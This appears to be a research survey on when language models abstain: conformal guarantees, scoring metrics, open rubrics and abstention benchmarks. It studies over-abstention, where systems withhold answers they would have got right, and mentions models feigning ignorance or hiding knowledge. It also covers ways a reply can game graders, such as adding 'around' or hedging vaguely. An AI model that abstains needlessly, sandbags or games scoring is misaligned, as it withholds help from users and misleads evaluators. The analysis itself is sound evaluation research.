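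*Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) gives a guarantee that holds only as the calibration set grows without limit. A stricter cut-off can raise the risk, which the usual proof for conformal risk control assumes cannot happen. For example, if a system gives 100 answers, 10 of them wrong, and a stricter cut-off removes 20 right ones, the risk rises from 10% to 12.5%.

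Xu and colleagues set the share of questions the system should answer, then calculate how often those answers will be right. Suppose a model gets 400 of 1,000 calibration questions right, and the developer wants it to answer half of all questions. If the most confident half includes 90% of the right answers, 360 of the 500 answers given are right, and the formula guarantees about 72% accuracy. The derivation treats the 40% accuracy on the calibration set as exact, although it is an estimate. Across six datasets, the method's answers were right 75% of the time on average, the best result among the methods compared.

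Looking for more evidence can reduce abstention without raising the error limit. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) studies language models that grade other models' answers. When a grade is too uncertain, the grader evaluates the answer a second way before abstaining. It graded more answers this way than it would have by abstaining immediately, and the observed error rate among its verdicts stayed at or below the target in every configuration.

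### Deleting claims from a longer reply

A system can also withhold part of a reply. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) introduced conformal factuality, which removes the claims a system is least sure of. *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) sets out the steps. A program splits each calibration reply into claims, gives each a confidence score, and checks them against a reference answer. The score for the whole reply is the highest score among its false claims, because the cut-off must exceed that score to remove them all. With 1,000 replies and an error rate of 10%, the cut-off is again the 901st score. The system deletes any claim in a new reply that scores below the cut-off. At least 90% of filtered replies should then contain no false claims.

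Suppose a reply about paracetamol says that it relieves pain, that tablets usually contain 500 milligrams and that the daily limit is 4 grams. If the claim about the limit falls below the cut-off, the method removes it, and the rest resembles the partial reply from the introduction, now with a guarantee of accuracy. If all three claims fall below the cut-off, the reply is empty and so contains no false claims. For the same reason, *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) scores factuality with a prompt that gives "I don't know" the top mark.

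The guarantee can also favour vague answers. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) describes conformal factuality as choosing, from a series of increasingly general claims, the most specific one that meets the guarantee. The method might replace "the limit is 4 grams" with "the limit is between 3 and 5 grams", and then with "there is a limit", which is certainly true but unhelpful.

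Deleting claims one by one can leave a conclusion without the steps that support it. To address this, Rubin-Toles and colleagues developed a method that maps which claims depend on which and keeps the remaining ones coherent. But *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) points out that a correct map may not be available in practice. Asking a language model to fill the gaps is easier, but the model may add false claims after filtering.

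### Subgroups and changes in the questions

These guarantees are averages over many questions. Suppose a system answers equal numbers of easy and hard questions, and gets 2% of the easy ones and 18% of the hard ones wrong. Its overall risk is 10%, which meets a 10% cap, but 18% of the answers are wrong for someone who asks only hard questions. If hard questions later make up three quarters of those it answers, the overall risk rises to 14%. Angelopoulos and Bates warn that the basic form of conformal prediction tends to fall short of its guarantee on hard subgroups and exceed it on easy ones. They add that no method can make the guarantee hold separately for every kind of input without further assumptions.

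In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) measured how often models exceed a risk cap when the test questions are harder than the calibration questions. They gave three small models science questions from school tests and set a 10% cap on the risk among the questions the models answered. A third of the calibration questions were hard, compared with half of the test questions. Over 500 random splits of the data, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B exceeded the cap in 47%, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B in 32% and Google's Gemma-3-4B in 15%.

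Even without the change in difficulty, the models exceeded the cap in 9% to 11% of splits, although the method is supposed to keep this to 5%. Salem and colleagues blame the small calibration set. Another likely reason is that the standard method tried 100 cut-offs without correcting for the number tried.

The experiment counted a question as hard when the model being tested was unsure of the answer, which could itself have caused the failure. Salem and colleagues repeated the experiment using a different model's confidence to measure difficulty, and the three models still exceeded the cap in 31% to 39% of splits. Using separate cut-offs for easy, medium and hard questions nearly stopped Qwen and Llama from exceeding the cap, but not Gemma, whose confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy.

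Changing the prompt can break the guarantee even when the questions stay the same. When Salem and colleagues asked Qwen to reason step by step but kept the old cut-off, its risk rose to 20.3%, twice the cap. Recalibrating with the new prompt brought the risk down to 6.7%, but coverage fell from 67% to 36%.

A mismatch between the calibration questions and the questions being answered can also make a system decline too often. Qwen answered 85% of the science questions with a cut-off calibrated on questions of the same kind. With a cut-off calibrated on MMLU-Pro, a harder test with ten options per question, it answered none. It therefore made no errors, and an audit that checked only the error cap would have found nothing wrong.

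### Unnecessary abstentions under a valid guarantee

A conformal cut-off can make a system decline a question because its confidence score is poor, the calibration set is small, or the answer key contains mistakes. None of these means that the system's answer would have been wrong. Salem and colleagues flipped 10% of the calibration labels at random, so that some right answers counted as wrong and some wrong answers as right. Qwen's coverage fell from 85% to 8.5%, although the model itself had not changed.

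*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) compares abstention rules under the same two limits. The system could answer at most 15% of the questions that have no answer, and at most 50% of the answerable ones it would get wrong. With Llama-3.1-8B, a cut-off on confidence alone met both limits but let through only 5 of the 16 right answers in the test. A rule that also estimated whether the question had an answer met both limits and let through 12, so the first rule withheld at least seven right answers unnecessarily. Sixteen is a small sample, but even one such case shows that a rule can have a valid guarantee and still abstain when it doesn't need to.

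Whether an abstention was unwarranted also depends on the stakes, which are not part of the guarantee. To protect every difficulty group at once, Salem and colleagues' method reduced Qwen's average coverage from 85% to 48% and its average risk from 7% to 1.8%. Both risks are below the 10% cap. Per 1,000 questions, the method gave about 371 fewer answers, of which some 320 would have been right and 51 wrong. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 4, giving those answers would have gained 116 points. If a wrong one loses 9, it would have lost 139.

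*Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) uses proofs checked by the program Lean to decide whether to accept a model's answer to a mathematical problem. It states explicitly that its guarantee covers only the answers it accepts, not the unresolved ones. Failure to find a proof does not count as evidence that an answer is wrong, since the search may have missed a valid proof.

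Developers could check for unnecessary abstentions using the calibration set they already have. It contains the correct answers to the questions the system declines, so they can count how many of those it would have got right. Xu and colleagues calculate the share of correct answers that pass the cut-off as a step towards their guarantee. If developers published that share alongside the risk, readers could see how much correct information the system withholds to keep its risk under the cap, at least for questions like those in the calibration set.

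## Scoring: how the choice of measure changes which model looks best

A test of a language model produces three main counts: right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Most published comparisons reduce these to one number, and the ranking can depend on which number they use. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*. A cautious model answers 5% of the questions and gets 99% of those right, while a bold one answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. On a test of 10,000 questions, the cautious model gives 495 right answers and 5 wrong ones, and the bold model gives 7,200 right answers and 800 wrong ones.

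### Six scores for the same two models

Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model gets right. Accuracy on answered questions excludes abstentions. A third measure is the share of all questions that the model answers wrongly, which conformal abstention caps.

SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions from OpenAI, comes with an F-score. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, define it as the harmonic mean of accuracy and accuracy on answered questions, a kind of average that stays low if either is low. With c right answers, i wrong ones and n abstentions,

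F = 2c / (2c + 2i + n).

The net score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly, equivalent to an error penalty of 1. The testing company Artificial Analysis publishes a "hallucination rate", the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that are not fully correct, including abstentions.

| Measure (better score in bold) | Cautious model | Bold model | An abstention is worth | Score for declining everything |
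|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.95% | **72%** | The same as a wrong answer | 0%, the worst possible |
| Share of all questions answered wrongly | **0.05%** | 8% | The same as a right answer | 0%, the best possible |
| Accuracy on answered questions | **99%** | 90% | Nothing, as it drops out | Undefined |
| F-score | 9.4% | **80%** | At most half a right answer | 0%, the worst possible |
| Net score | 4.9 | **64** | Midway between right and wrong | 0, better than any model with more wrong answers than right |
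| Artificial Analysis's hallucination rate | **0.05%** | 29% | More than a right answer | 0%, the best possible |

Each model scores better on three measures. A higher error penalty would also change the order. With a penalty of 9, the bold model's 800 errors exactly cancel its 7,200 right answers, so it scores 0 and the cautious model scores slightly higher.

Accuracy on answered questions is the easiest of the six to manipulate, since a model can reach 100% by answering one easy question and declining the rest. The F-score prevents that, but it encourages guessing. Answering a question with probability p of being right, instead of declining it, adds 2p on average to the numerator of the F-score and 1 to the denominator, so the score rises if p is more than half its current value. The incentive to guess is therefore strongest for the models that know the least. A model with an F-score of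 80% gains by guessing whenever it is more than 40% sure, and one with an F-score of 10% whenever it is more than 5% sure.

In Wei and colleagues' 2024 results, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini had almost the same F-score, 8.2% and 8.6%, but Claude 3 Haiku answered 20% of the questions wrongly and GPT-4o mini 91%. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the F-score always rewards guessing when a model is more than 50% confident, and offer a score with a penalty for errors as an alternative. *Thomson* (2026), a report on a new language model, still uses the F-score for a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA because it makes abstention "neither free nor fatal".

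Artificial Analysis's hallucination rate is meant to show how often a model makes something up when it doesn't know the answer. It is calculated as the share of non-correct responses that are errors, which works if the model declines only what it doesn't know. But if the bold model correctly answered 1,000 of the 2,000 questions it had declined, its hallucination rate would rise from 29% to 44%, because it would have the same 800 errors and fewer non-correct responses. Zhang and colleagues use the same name for the share of all questions answered wrongly, so the bold model's original rate would be 8% by their definition instead of 29%.

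These differences affect real rankings. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes Artificial Analysis's test of 6,000 questions in fields such as law and health. When the test launched, OpenAI's GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, at 39%, but Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score with an accuracy of 36%. Claude 4.5 Haiku had one of the lower hallucination rates, 26%, but its accuracy was only 16%, so it answered about 22% of all questions wrongly, more than it got right. On the current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a different model leads on each of the three measures.

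Only three of the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested had a net score above zero, so a program that declined every question would have come fourth. Even the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions.

### What a grader counts as an abstention

All six measures depend on which replies count as abstentions. In SimpleQA, a language model classifies the replies using written instructions. If the true answer is 120,000, then under these instructions "100,000" is wrong but "around 100,000" is not attempted, because it neither confirms nor contradicts the figure. Adding "around" turns an error into an abstention, which raises the model's score by 9 points if the error penalty is 9. A wrong name, however, is still an error even if the model says it isn't sure.

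SimpleQA's "not attempted" category covers an honest "I don't know", a strategically vague reply and a suggestion that the user search the internet. Other graders define abstention differently. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) classified the same replies in two ways. A language model that judged their content found that one system abstained on 20% of questions, but a program that looked for a phrase such as "I don't know" in the first sentence found 1%.

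Graders can also mistake a long non-answer for an answer. *Beyond Recall* (2026), a study of personalized AI, audited the marks that five language models had given to replies and found that some non-answers, such as "Are you asking about X or Y?", had received more than the lowest mark. The tested models that hedged more elaborately gained more from these errors.

TruthfulQA, a 2022 benchmark by Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans, was an early attempt to catch empty answers. It scores truth and informativeness separately. "I have no comment" passes on truth but fails on informativeness, so a model can't score well on both by declining to answer. But "I don't know" also fails on informativeness when nobody knows the answer, so the two scores don't show whether the model could have given a better one.

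### Comparing models at the same coverage

The bold model might also get 99% right if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about. Zhang and colleagues therefore argue that a fair comparison must hold coverage fixed. They add that a model can lower its share of wrong answers by withholding answers at random, which takes no judgement.

A risk-coverage curve shows how a system's risk changes as it answers more of the questions. The tester sorts the questions by the system's confidence, lowers the cut-off for answering step by step, and plots the risk at each coverage. The earlier system's confidence is accurate, at 95% on 40 of 100 questions, 80% on another 30 and 50% on the last 30. Its expected risk is 5% at a coverage of 40%, about 11% at 70%, and 23% when it answers everything.

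*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) plots such curves for six models on two sets of scientific questions. The models differed only modestly in accuracy, but declining to answer the least certain questions reduced risk substantially, a larger effect that a ranking by accuracy alone would not show.

The area under the curve is the average risk over all coverages. Lower is better, and the system above scores about 10%. This measure doesn't reward blanket declining, because the average includes the risk at full coverage. But *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) shows that it gives too much weight to errors made with high confidence.

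Suppose a system answers ten questions, ranked from most to least confident, and gets one wrong. If the error ranks first, the risk is 100% after one answer, 50% after two, 33% after three and so on, for an average of 29%. If the error ranks second, the average is 19%, and if it ranks last, 1%. Moving the error from second place to first adds 10 points, while moving it from tenth to ninth adds only about 1. This average, the area under the risk-coverage curve, can get worse even when a model becomes more accurate and separates right answers from wrong ones as well as before.

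Traub and colleagues' alternative replaces risk with the share of all questions that are answered wrongly. In the example, each step up the ranking then adds exactly 1 point. At a single cut-off, a model could score well on this measure by declining every question, but averaging over every coverage level prevents that. On five of six image datasets, the new measure substantially changed the ranking of 13 ways to estimate confidence.

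Ties in confidence cause a more practical problem. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) examines two programs that researchers have used to compute the area. One puts tied answers in an arbitrary order, which adds noise. The other lets the risk drop to zero below the lowest coverage that the cut-offs can reach, which favours methods that give many answers the same top score. Language models often produce such ties when they state their confidence in words or numbers. In Moon's tests, their stated confidence was nearly always close to the maximum.

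A model that decides for itself when to abstain has a single coverage and risk instead of a curve. Testers can still compare it with a system that has an adjustable cut-off by setting the cut-off so that both answer the same share of questions. The one with the lower risk is better at that coverage. Two curves may cross, so the system with the lower risk at 20% coverage can have the higher risk at 80%. The comparison is also imprecise if both systems answer very few questions.

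A model can achieve lower risk at matched coverage by knowing more, not only by judging better when to abstain. Zhang and colleagues separate the two effects when both systems start from the same model. Suppose that model gets 300 of 1,000 questions wrong, and each system must decline 200. One system keeps the model's answers and withholds 160 wrong ones. The other corrects 40 answers through extra training and withholds 120 wrong ones. Both make 140 errors in 800 answers, a risk of 17.5%, but 80% of the first system's abstentions prevented an error, compared with 60% of the second's.

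### What popular benchmarks reward

In a 2026 *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks used by four well-known leaderboards in mid-2025. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". These included Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and SWE-bench, a test of fixing software bugs in which admitting failure scores the same as submitting a faulty fix.

The exception is WildBench, in which language models score replies to real users' requests out of 10. A reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4, while a fair reply with some factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. So even this benchmark may score an honest "I don't know" below a partly invented answer.

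Humanity's Last Exam also reports how well calibrated models are, but Kalai and colleagues point out that calibration doesn't measure hallucination. A model that answers every question wrong and states 0% confidence each time is perfectly calibrated.

The survey covers only headline scores. HELM, the collection behind one of the leaderboards, also contains a bias test in which "I don't know" is often the right answer. In one question, a Christian and a Muslim were both seen fleeing after a bombing, and the model must answer who likely planted the bomb. But developers and the public pay more attention to the headline scores. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) had already argued for changing how popular benchmarks are scored instead of adding more hallucination tests.

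### Stating the penalty in the question

If the prompt doesn't state the penalty for errors, a model that guesses as it would on a normal exam will lose points however good its judgement is. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose open rubrics, which, unlike closed ones, state in the question how errors and abstentions will affect the score.

They tested the idea in February 2026 with all 4,326 SimpleQA questions and four models: Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. They wanted to know which kind of scoring would encourage a developer to adopt a consistency check, a simple method for reducing hallucinations. The model answers each question twice and judges whether its answers agree. If they do, it gives the first one; otherwise it abstains.

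| Model | Closed rubric, penalty 0 | Closed rubric, penalty 1 | Open rubric, penalty 0 | Open rubric, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| with check | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| with check | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| with check | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
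| with check | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.17 |

With a closed rubric and no penalty, which is ordinary accuracy, the check lowered every model's score. The difference between the two closed-rubric scores in the table is the share of questions answered wrongly. The check cut Gemini's wrong answers from 28% of questions to 9%, but also cut its right answers from 71% to 61%. For GPT-5, it cut wrong answers by 30 percentage points and right answers by 7. Most people would welcome that trade, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check.

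With an open rubric, the check raised every model's score at every penalty. The small gains at a stated penalty of zero follow from the design. For that setting, Kalai and colleagues changed the check so that the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, which meant it couldn't lose accuracy by declining and gained from a second attempt. The results with a nonzero penalty don't have this problem. Stating a penalty of 1 also raised all four models' scores without the check, most of all Grok 4's, from 0.02 to 0.22.

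At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models had negative scores without the check, so each would have done better by declining every question. A negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right at a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9. Kalai and colleagues conclude that the models were strongly overconfident.

This result looks worse on SimpleQA than it would on everyday questions, partly because the question writers kept only questions that at least one of four OpenAI models had got wrong. Wei and colleagues also estimate that about 3% of the questions are faulty, for example because they have two correct answers. A perfect model marked wrong on all of those would score 0.70 instead of 1 at a penalty of 9. Faulty questions lower scores more as the penalty rises, so a test with high penalties needs a more accurate answer key.

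Kalai and colleagues also describe limits of open rubrics. Users rarely state the stakes, so closed rubrics are closer to normal use. A closed-rubric test with suitable penalties could also measure whether a model can judge for itself how serious an error would be, information that an open rubric provides in advance. Sorting replies into right, wrong and abstention is also crude, because a reply such as "I would guess 4 grams, but check the packet" fits none of these categories.

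### Whether models follow the stated penalty

An open rubric tests judgement only if models apply it. The leading models had mostly abstained more as the threshold rose, and Moon tested whether 12 versions of four small open models would do the same, using Kalai and colleagues' wording. In half of the trials, he added a line telling the model to reply only with its answer or "I abstain". The table gives the average share of 500 questions on which the models abstained.

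| | No scoring rule | Threshold 50% | Threshold 75% | Threshold 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the added line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the added line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The added line had a huge effect, but the threshold had almost none. Without the line, the models abstained slightly less as the threshold rose. A model that declines a question at a threshold of 50% shouldn't answer it at 90%, unless the wording has changed its confidence in its answer. Yet up to 40% of a model's questions had at least one such reversal across five thresholds.

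The models might have failed because they couldn't estimate their chances of being right. To test this, Moon showed them their own answer, told them the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. At a stated probability of 70%, for example, a model should give the answer if the threshold is 50% and withhold it if the threshold is 90%. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the 12 versions averaged 0.04. Two larger models, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and Microsoft's Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31. But when they had to decide without being told the probability, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed their abstention rate by only about 3 points.

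With the added line, abstention was already too high to rise much. That can't explain the results without the line, where abstention had plenty of room to rise. Moon's models had at most 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), so the results may not apply to the leading models. The results show that a model can abstain more under an open rubric because the wording suggests it, without weighing the penalty. Moon recommends that testers report how often a model abstains, whether its decisions change with the threshold, and which questions it answers.

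### Asking again with abstention ruled out

None of these scores includes the answers a model withheld, so testers can't use them to identify unwarranted abstentions. In a forced-answer check, the tester asks the declined questions again, tells the model to make its best guess, and counts how many it gets right.

Results from Kalai and colleagues allow a rough version of this check. They asked two smaller OpenAI models, GPT-5-mini and o4-mini, the SimpleQA questions as usual, and then again with an open rubric that had no penalty and included an instruction never to abstain.

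| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, usual question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, usual question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini on the usual questions, although it gives more than three times as many wrong answers. When both have to guess, GPT-5-mini is slightly ahead, so its lower accuracy on the usual questions came from declining to answer rather than from a lack of knowledge.

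When told to guess, GPT-5-mini answered another 61.7% of the questions. Its right answers rose by 5.8 points and its wrong ones by 55.9, so only about 9% of the extra answers were right, compared with 43% of those it gave without the instruction. Declining these questions as a group therefore scores better whenever the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about a tenth of the credit for a right one. The 9% is an estimate from totals, since the model may have changed some of its other answers between the two runs. An exact check would track each declined question across both runs. On a multiple-choice test, it would also have to allow for luck, since blind guesses among four options are right 25% of the time.

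A model can decline many questions it should have answered even when its forced answers to the declined questions have a low average accuracy. With a threshold of 50% and the line offering "I abstain", one of Moon's models declined 483 of 500 questions, and its forced answers to those were right 32% of the time. Moon also tried a cut-off outside the model. He asked each model how likely its forced answer was to be correct, and adjusted its estimates using questions with known answers. At the same threshold, this method answered 46% of the questions on average across the 12 versions and got 71% of them right. The models had therefore declined many questions that could have been identified as worth answering from their own corrected estimates.

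The adjustment has to suit the questions. When Moon calibrated the cut-off on one set of trivia questions and applied it to a set about less familiar subjects, it did worse at a 75% threshold than declining every question would have.

If a model repeatedly answers correctly when it is forced to answer, that can show it was feigning ignorance when it abstained. Wrong answers are weaker evidence that its ignorance is real, because the model may guess carelessly when the instructions say that errors don't matter, and a model trained to hide its knowledge of a subject may keep hiding it.

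## Benchmark results: unanswerable questions and gaps in knowledge

Testers can use two kinds of question to check whether a model declines when it should. Some questions can't be answered as posed, such as how much of a drug to give a dog of unknown weight, so the tester knows the right response in advance. Others are hard factual questions that have an answer the model may not know. The right response to these depends on what that particular model knows, which most tests don't measure.

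### Questions with no answer as posed

In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets. They chose 17 of the datasets from a shortlist of 82 and made the other three by deleting everything but the final question from maths and science problems. They sort the unanswerable questions into six categories. The dog example in the table is theirs, and the other examples are illustrations.

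| Category | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Nobody has established the answer | Is there life outside the solar system? |
| False premise | The question assumes something untrue | When did Einstein win his second Nobel Prize? |
| Stale | The answer may have changed since the model's training | Who is the prime minister of Japan? |
| Subjective | The answer depends on one's point of view | Is loyalty more important than honesty? |
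| Underspecified context | A necessary fact is missing | My dog was prescribed 5 mg/kg of prednisone. How much should I give her? |
| Underspecified intent | The user's meaning is unclear | How far is Springfield? |

Their main measure is abstention recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. A model that abstained on every question would score 100%, so they also measured precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate, which was generally high.

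Recall ranged from nearly 100% on one set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on a set of medical questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 32B did best on average, but no model was best on every set. Model size made almost no difference, and Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters abstained about as well as the version with 8 billion.

More accurate models weren't reliably better at abstaining either. They tended to abstain better on the shortened school maths problems but worse on questions about recent events.

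Kirichenko and colleagues label a question about current events "stale", and count it as unanswerable, if its answer changed after the latest date covered by any tested model's training data. A model trained later may know the new answer, and a model with a search tool can look it up, so a tester who reuses the old labels could mark a correct answer as a failure to abstain.

### Reasoning training and abstention

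Reasoning models learn to write out a chain of thought before they answer, which has made them much better at maths and science. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two ordinary models with versions that had extra reasoning training. They paired Llama 3.3 70B with a version trained on output from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, and Qwen 2.5 32B with s1.1. Reasoning training lowered abstention by 24% on average, and abstention also fell on the maths and science questions that such training is meant to help with.

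The reasoning models often invented the missing fact and then solved the problem correctly for the invented value. Raising s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens (pieces of words) improved its accuracy but left abstention unchanged or made it worse. A similar experiment with OpenAI's o1 had mixed results.

Kirichenko and colleagues found one possible cause in a separate comparison of Tülu 3 models saved after each stage of training. Learning from example replies and from human preferences mostly improved abstention, except on questions with missing context. The last stage, which rewards answers that a program can check, made it worse. The researchers suspect that this kind of reward pushes models towards definite answers, though they didn't test that directly.

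The reasoning models expressed doubt in their chains of thought but still gave definite answers. This could mean that they detected the problem and ignored it, but some of the doubt may be habit, since s1.1's training encourages it to write "Wait" and criticize its own work. Precision fell when Kirichenko and colleagues counted doubts in the reasoning as abstentions, which fits the habit explanation.

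Adding a system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to a model) that described when to abstain raised recall in both ordinary and reasoning models without much loss of precision. This is better evidence that the models could have abstained more, because it shows they could recognize at least some of the unanswerable questions they had been answering.

All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and the 24% figure comes from only two pairs. The figure is good evidence of how reasoning training affected abstention at that time, but not of how well late-2026 models abstain, because developers have changed their training several times since then.

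### What the judge counts as abstaining

A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, classified replies as abstentions or not. Under its instructions, a reply counts as an abstention if it avoids answering directly, for example by admitting ignorance, expressing uncertainty, adding caveats or pointing out what is unanswerable. A detailed reply that answers only part of the question can also count.

This definition suits the dog question, where the best reply explains the calculation and asks for the weight. But it also covers several forms of evasion. "The right dose depends on many factors" avoids a direct answer without telling the owner which factor is missing. "I can't give veterinary advice" also fits the definition, although the model may not have detected that anything was missing. High recall therefore shows that a model withheld a definite answer, but not that it identified why there wasn't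 one.

The judge's labels matched human labels on 88% of a sample of replies. If it misjudged 12% of replies regardless of their type, its mistakes would shrink any real difference between models. For example, if one model abstained on 60% of unanswerable questions and another on 30%, the measured rates would be about 58% and 35%, a gap of 23 points instead of 30. Random mistakes therefore can't explain the drop after reasoning training.

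A judge biased against one style of reply could distort the comparison. The labelled sample came from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B and included no replies from the reasoning models being compared. If the judge often missed a brief caveat at the end of a long worked solution, the results would understate how often reasoning models abstain.

### Medical questions with a clue removed

Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) used multiple-choice questions in *Knowing When to Abstain*, so they didn't need a judge to interpret replies. They took 1,007 questions based on medical licensing exams and 1,000 from AMBOSS, a private collection of clinical questions. Each question had four versions, with its most important clue kept or removed and with or without "abstain" among the options. GPT-4.1-mini chose the clue and rewrote the question without it.

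The table shows results for the licensing questions when models answered without worked examples or step-by-step reasoning.

| Model | Right, complete question, no option to abstain | Right, clue removed, no option to abstain | Abstained, complete question | Abstained, clue removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82% | 69% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71% | 56% | 3% | 4% |
| Phi-4 | 69% | 54% | 1% | 3% |
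| Qwen 2.5 14B | 61% | 48% | 13% | 21% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 54% | 43% | 38% | 49% |

Removing the clue lowered accuracy by 11 to 15 points, but abstention rose by at most 11 points and barely rose in three models. None of the four OpenAI models ever abstained. The instructions may partly explain the low abstention rates, since they stated that exactly one option was correct and asked models to make their "best effort" to select it.

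GPT-4.1 still chose the right option for 69% of the questions without the clue, so not all of them are unanswerable. Whether it should answer or decline them as a group depends on the penalty for errors, because 69% is above the 50% threshold for answering when the penalty is 1 but below the 75% threshold when it is 3. A doctor with a real patient would usually ask for the missing fact instead.

Human reviewers judged that abstaining was appropriate for 38 of the 49 shortened questions they reviewed. The Qwen model they checked abstained on only five of those 38, a recall of 13%. It also abstained on two of the other 11, so its precision was five out of seven, or 71%. Machcha and colleagues conclude that the model rarely abstains unnecessarily. But a model that abstained at random would have a precision of about 78%, the share of questions for which abstaining was appropriate. Seven abstentions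 are too few to show that the model did worse than chance, but they are no evidence that it did better.

Machcha and colleagues' main conclusion is that offering an option to abstain makes models more uncertain, and does so far more than removing the clue. They measure uncertainty by the size of a conformal prediction set, the list of options that should include the right one 90% of the time. Part of the increase occurs only because the set has one more option to include. When GPT-4.1-nano reasoned step by step about the licensing questions, its set grew from exactly five options to exactly six. The set included every option both times, so the increase is not evidence of greater uncertainty. For Llama 3.1 8B, in the setting shown in the table, adding the abstain option and removing the clue each enlarged the set by about 0.4 options.

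Worked examples, some of which showed "abstain" as the correct choice, had inconsistent effects. On the shortened licensing questions, they raised Qwen3-8B's abstention rate from 13% to 29% but lowered Qwen3-14B's from 28% to 10%.

Machcha and colleagues also report that Qwen's "thinking mode" slightly reduced abstention, which would support the finding about reasoning training. However, most of the thinking-mode figures for AMBOSS equal the average of the results with and without worked examples, so they probably don't measure thinking. Some of GPT-4o's step-by-step results for complete and shortened questions are also identical to four decimal places, which suggests a copying error. The figures in the table above have neither problem.

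### Questions with answers the model may lack

Artificial Analysis's knowledge test, AA-Omniscience, uses questions with short, exact answers, such as the heating value of a type of coal. A program built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, removed ambiguous ones and checked that they were hard for leading models. The tested models can't search. They are told that if they don't know, "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer", but not how much better.

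The grader, another language model, sorts replies into right, partly right, wrong and not attempted. It defines abstention more narrowly than AbstentionBench's judge, but it can still count a guess as an abstention. Jackson and colleagues give the example of a model that says it doesn't know who proposed a certain thought experiment, but it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The correct answer is Ginet, and the grader's instructions count the reply as not attempted.

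A model's published accuracy and hallucination rate together show how often it was wrong. In November 2025, GPT-5 had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%. It therefore did not give a fully correct answer to 61% of the questions. Of those replies, 81% were wrong, so it answered 49% of all questions wrongly. It declined the remaining 12% or got them partly right.

The next table does the same for other models, using the net score (right answers minus wrong ones) where Artificial Analysis doesn't state one of the two figures. The results are approximate because the published figures are rounded.

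| Version | Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, November 2025 | GPT-5 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | −10 |
| | Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 33% | 48% | 5 |
| | Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% | −6 |
| Original, 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% | 43 |
| | MiniCPM5-1B | 0–1% | 1% | 98% | 1% | −1 |
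| Version 1.1, late 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |
| | Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |

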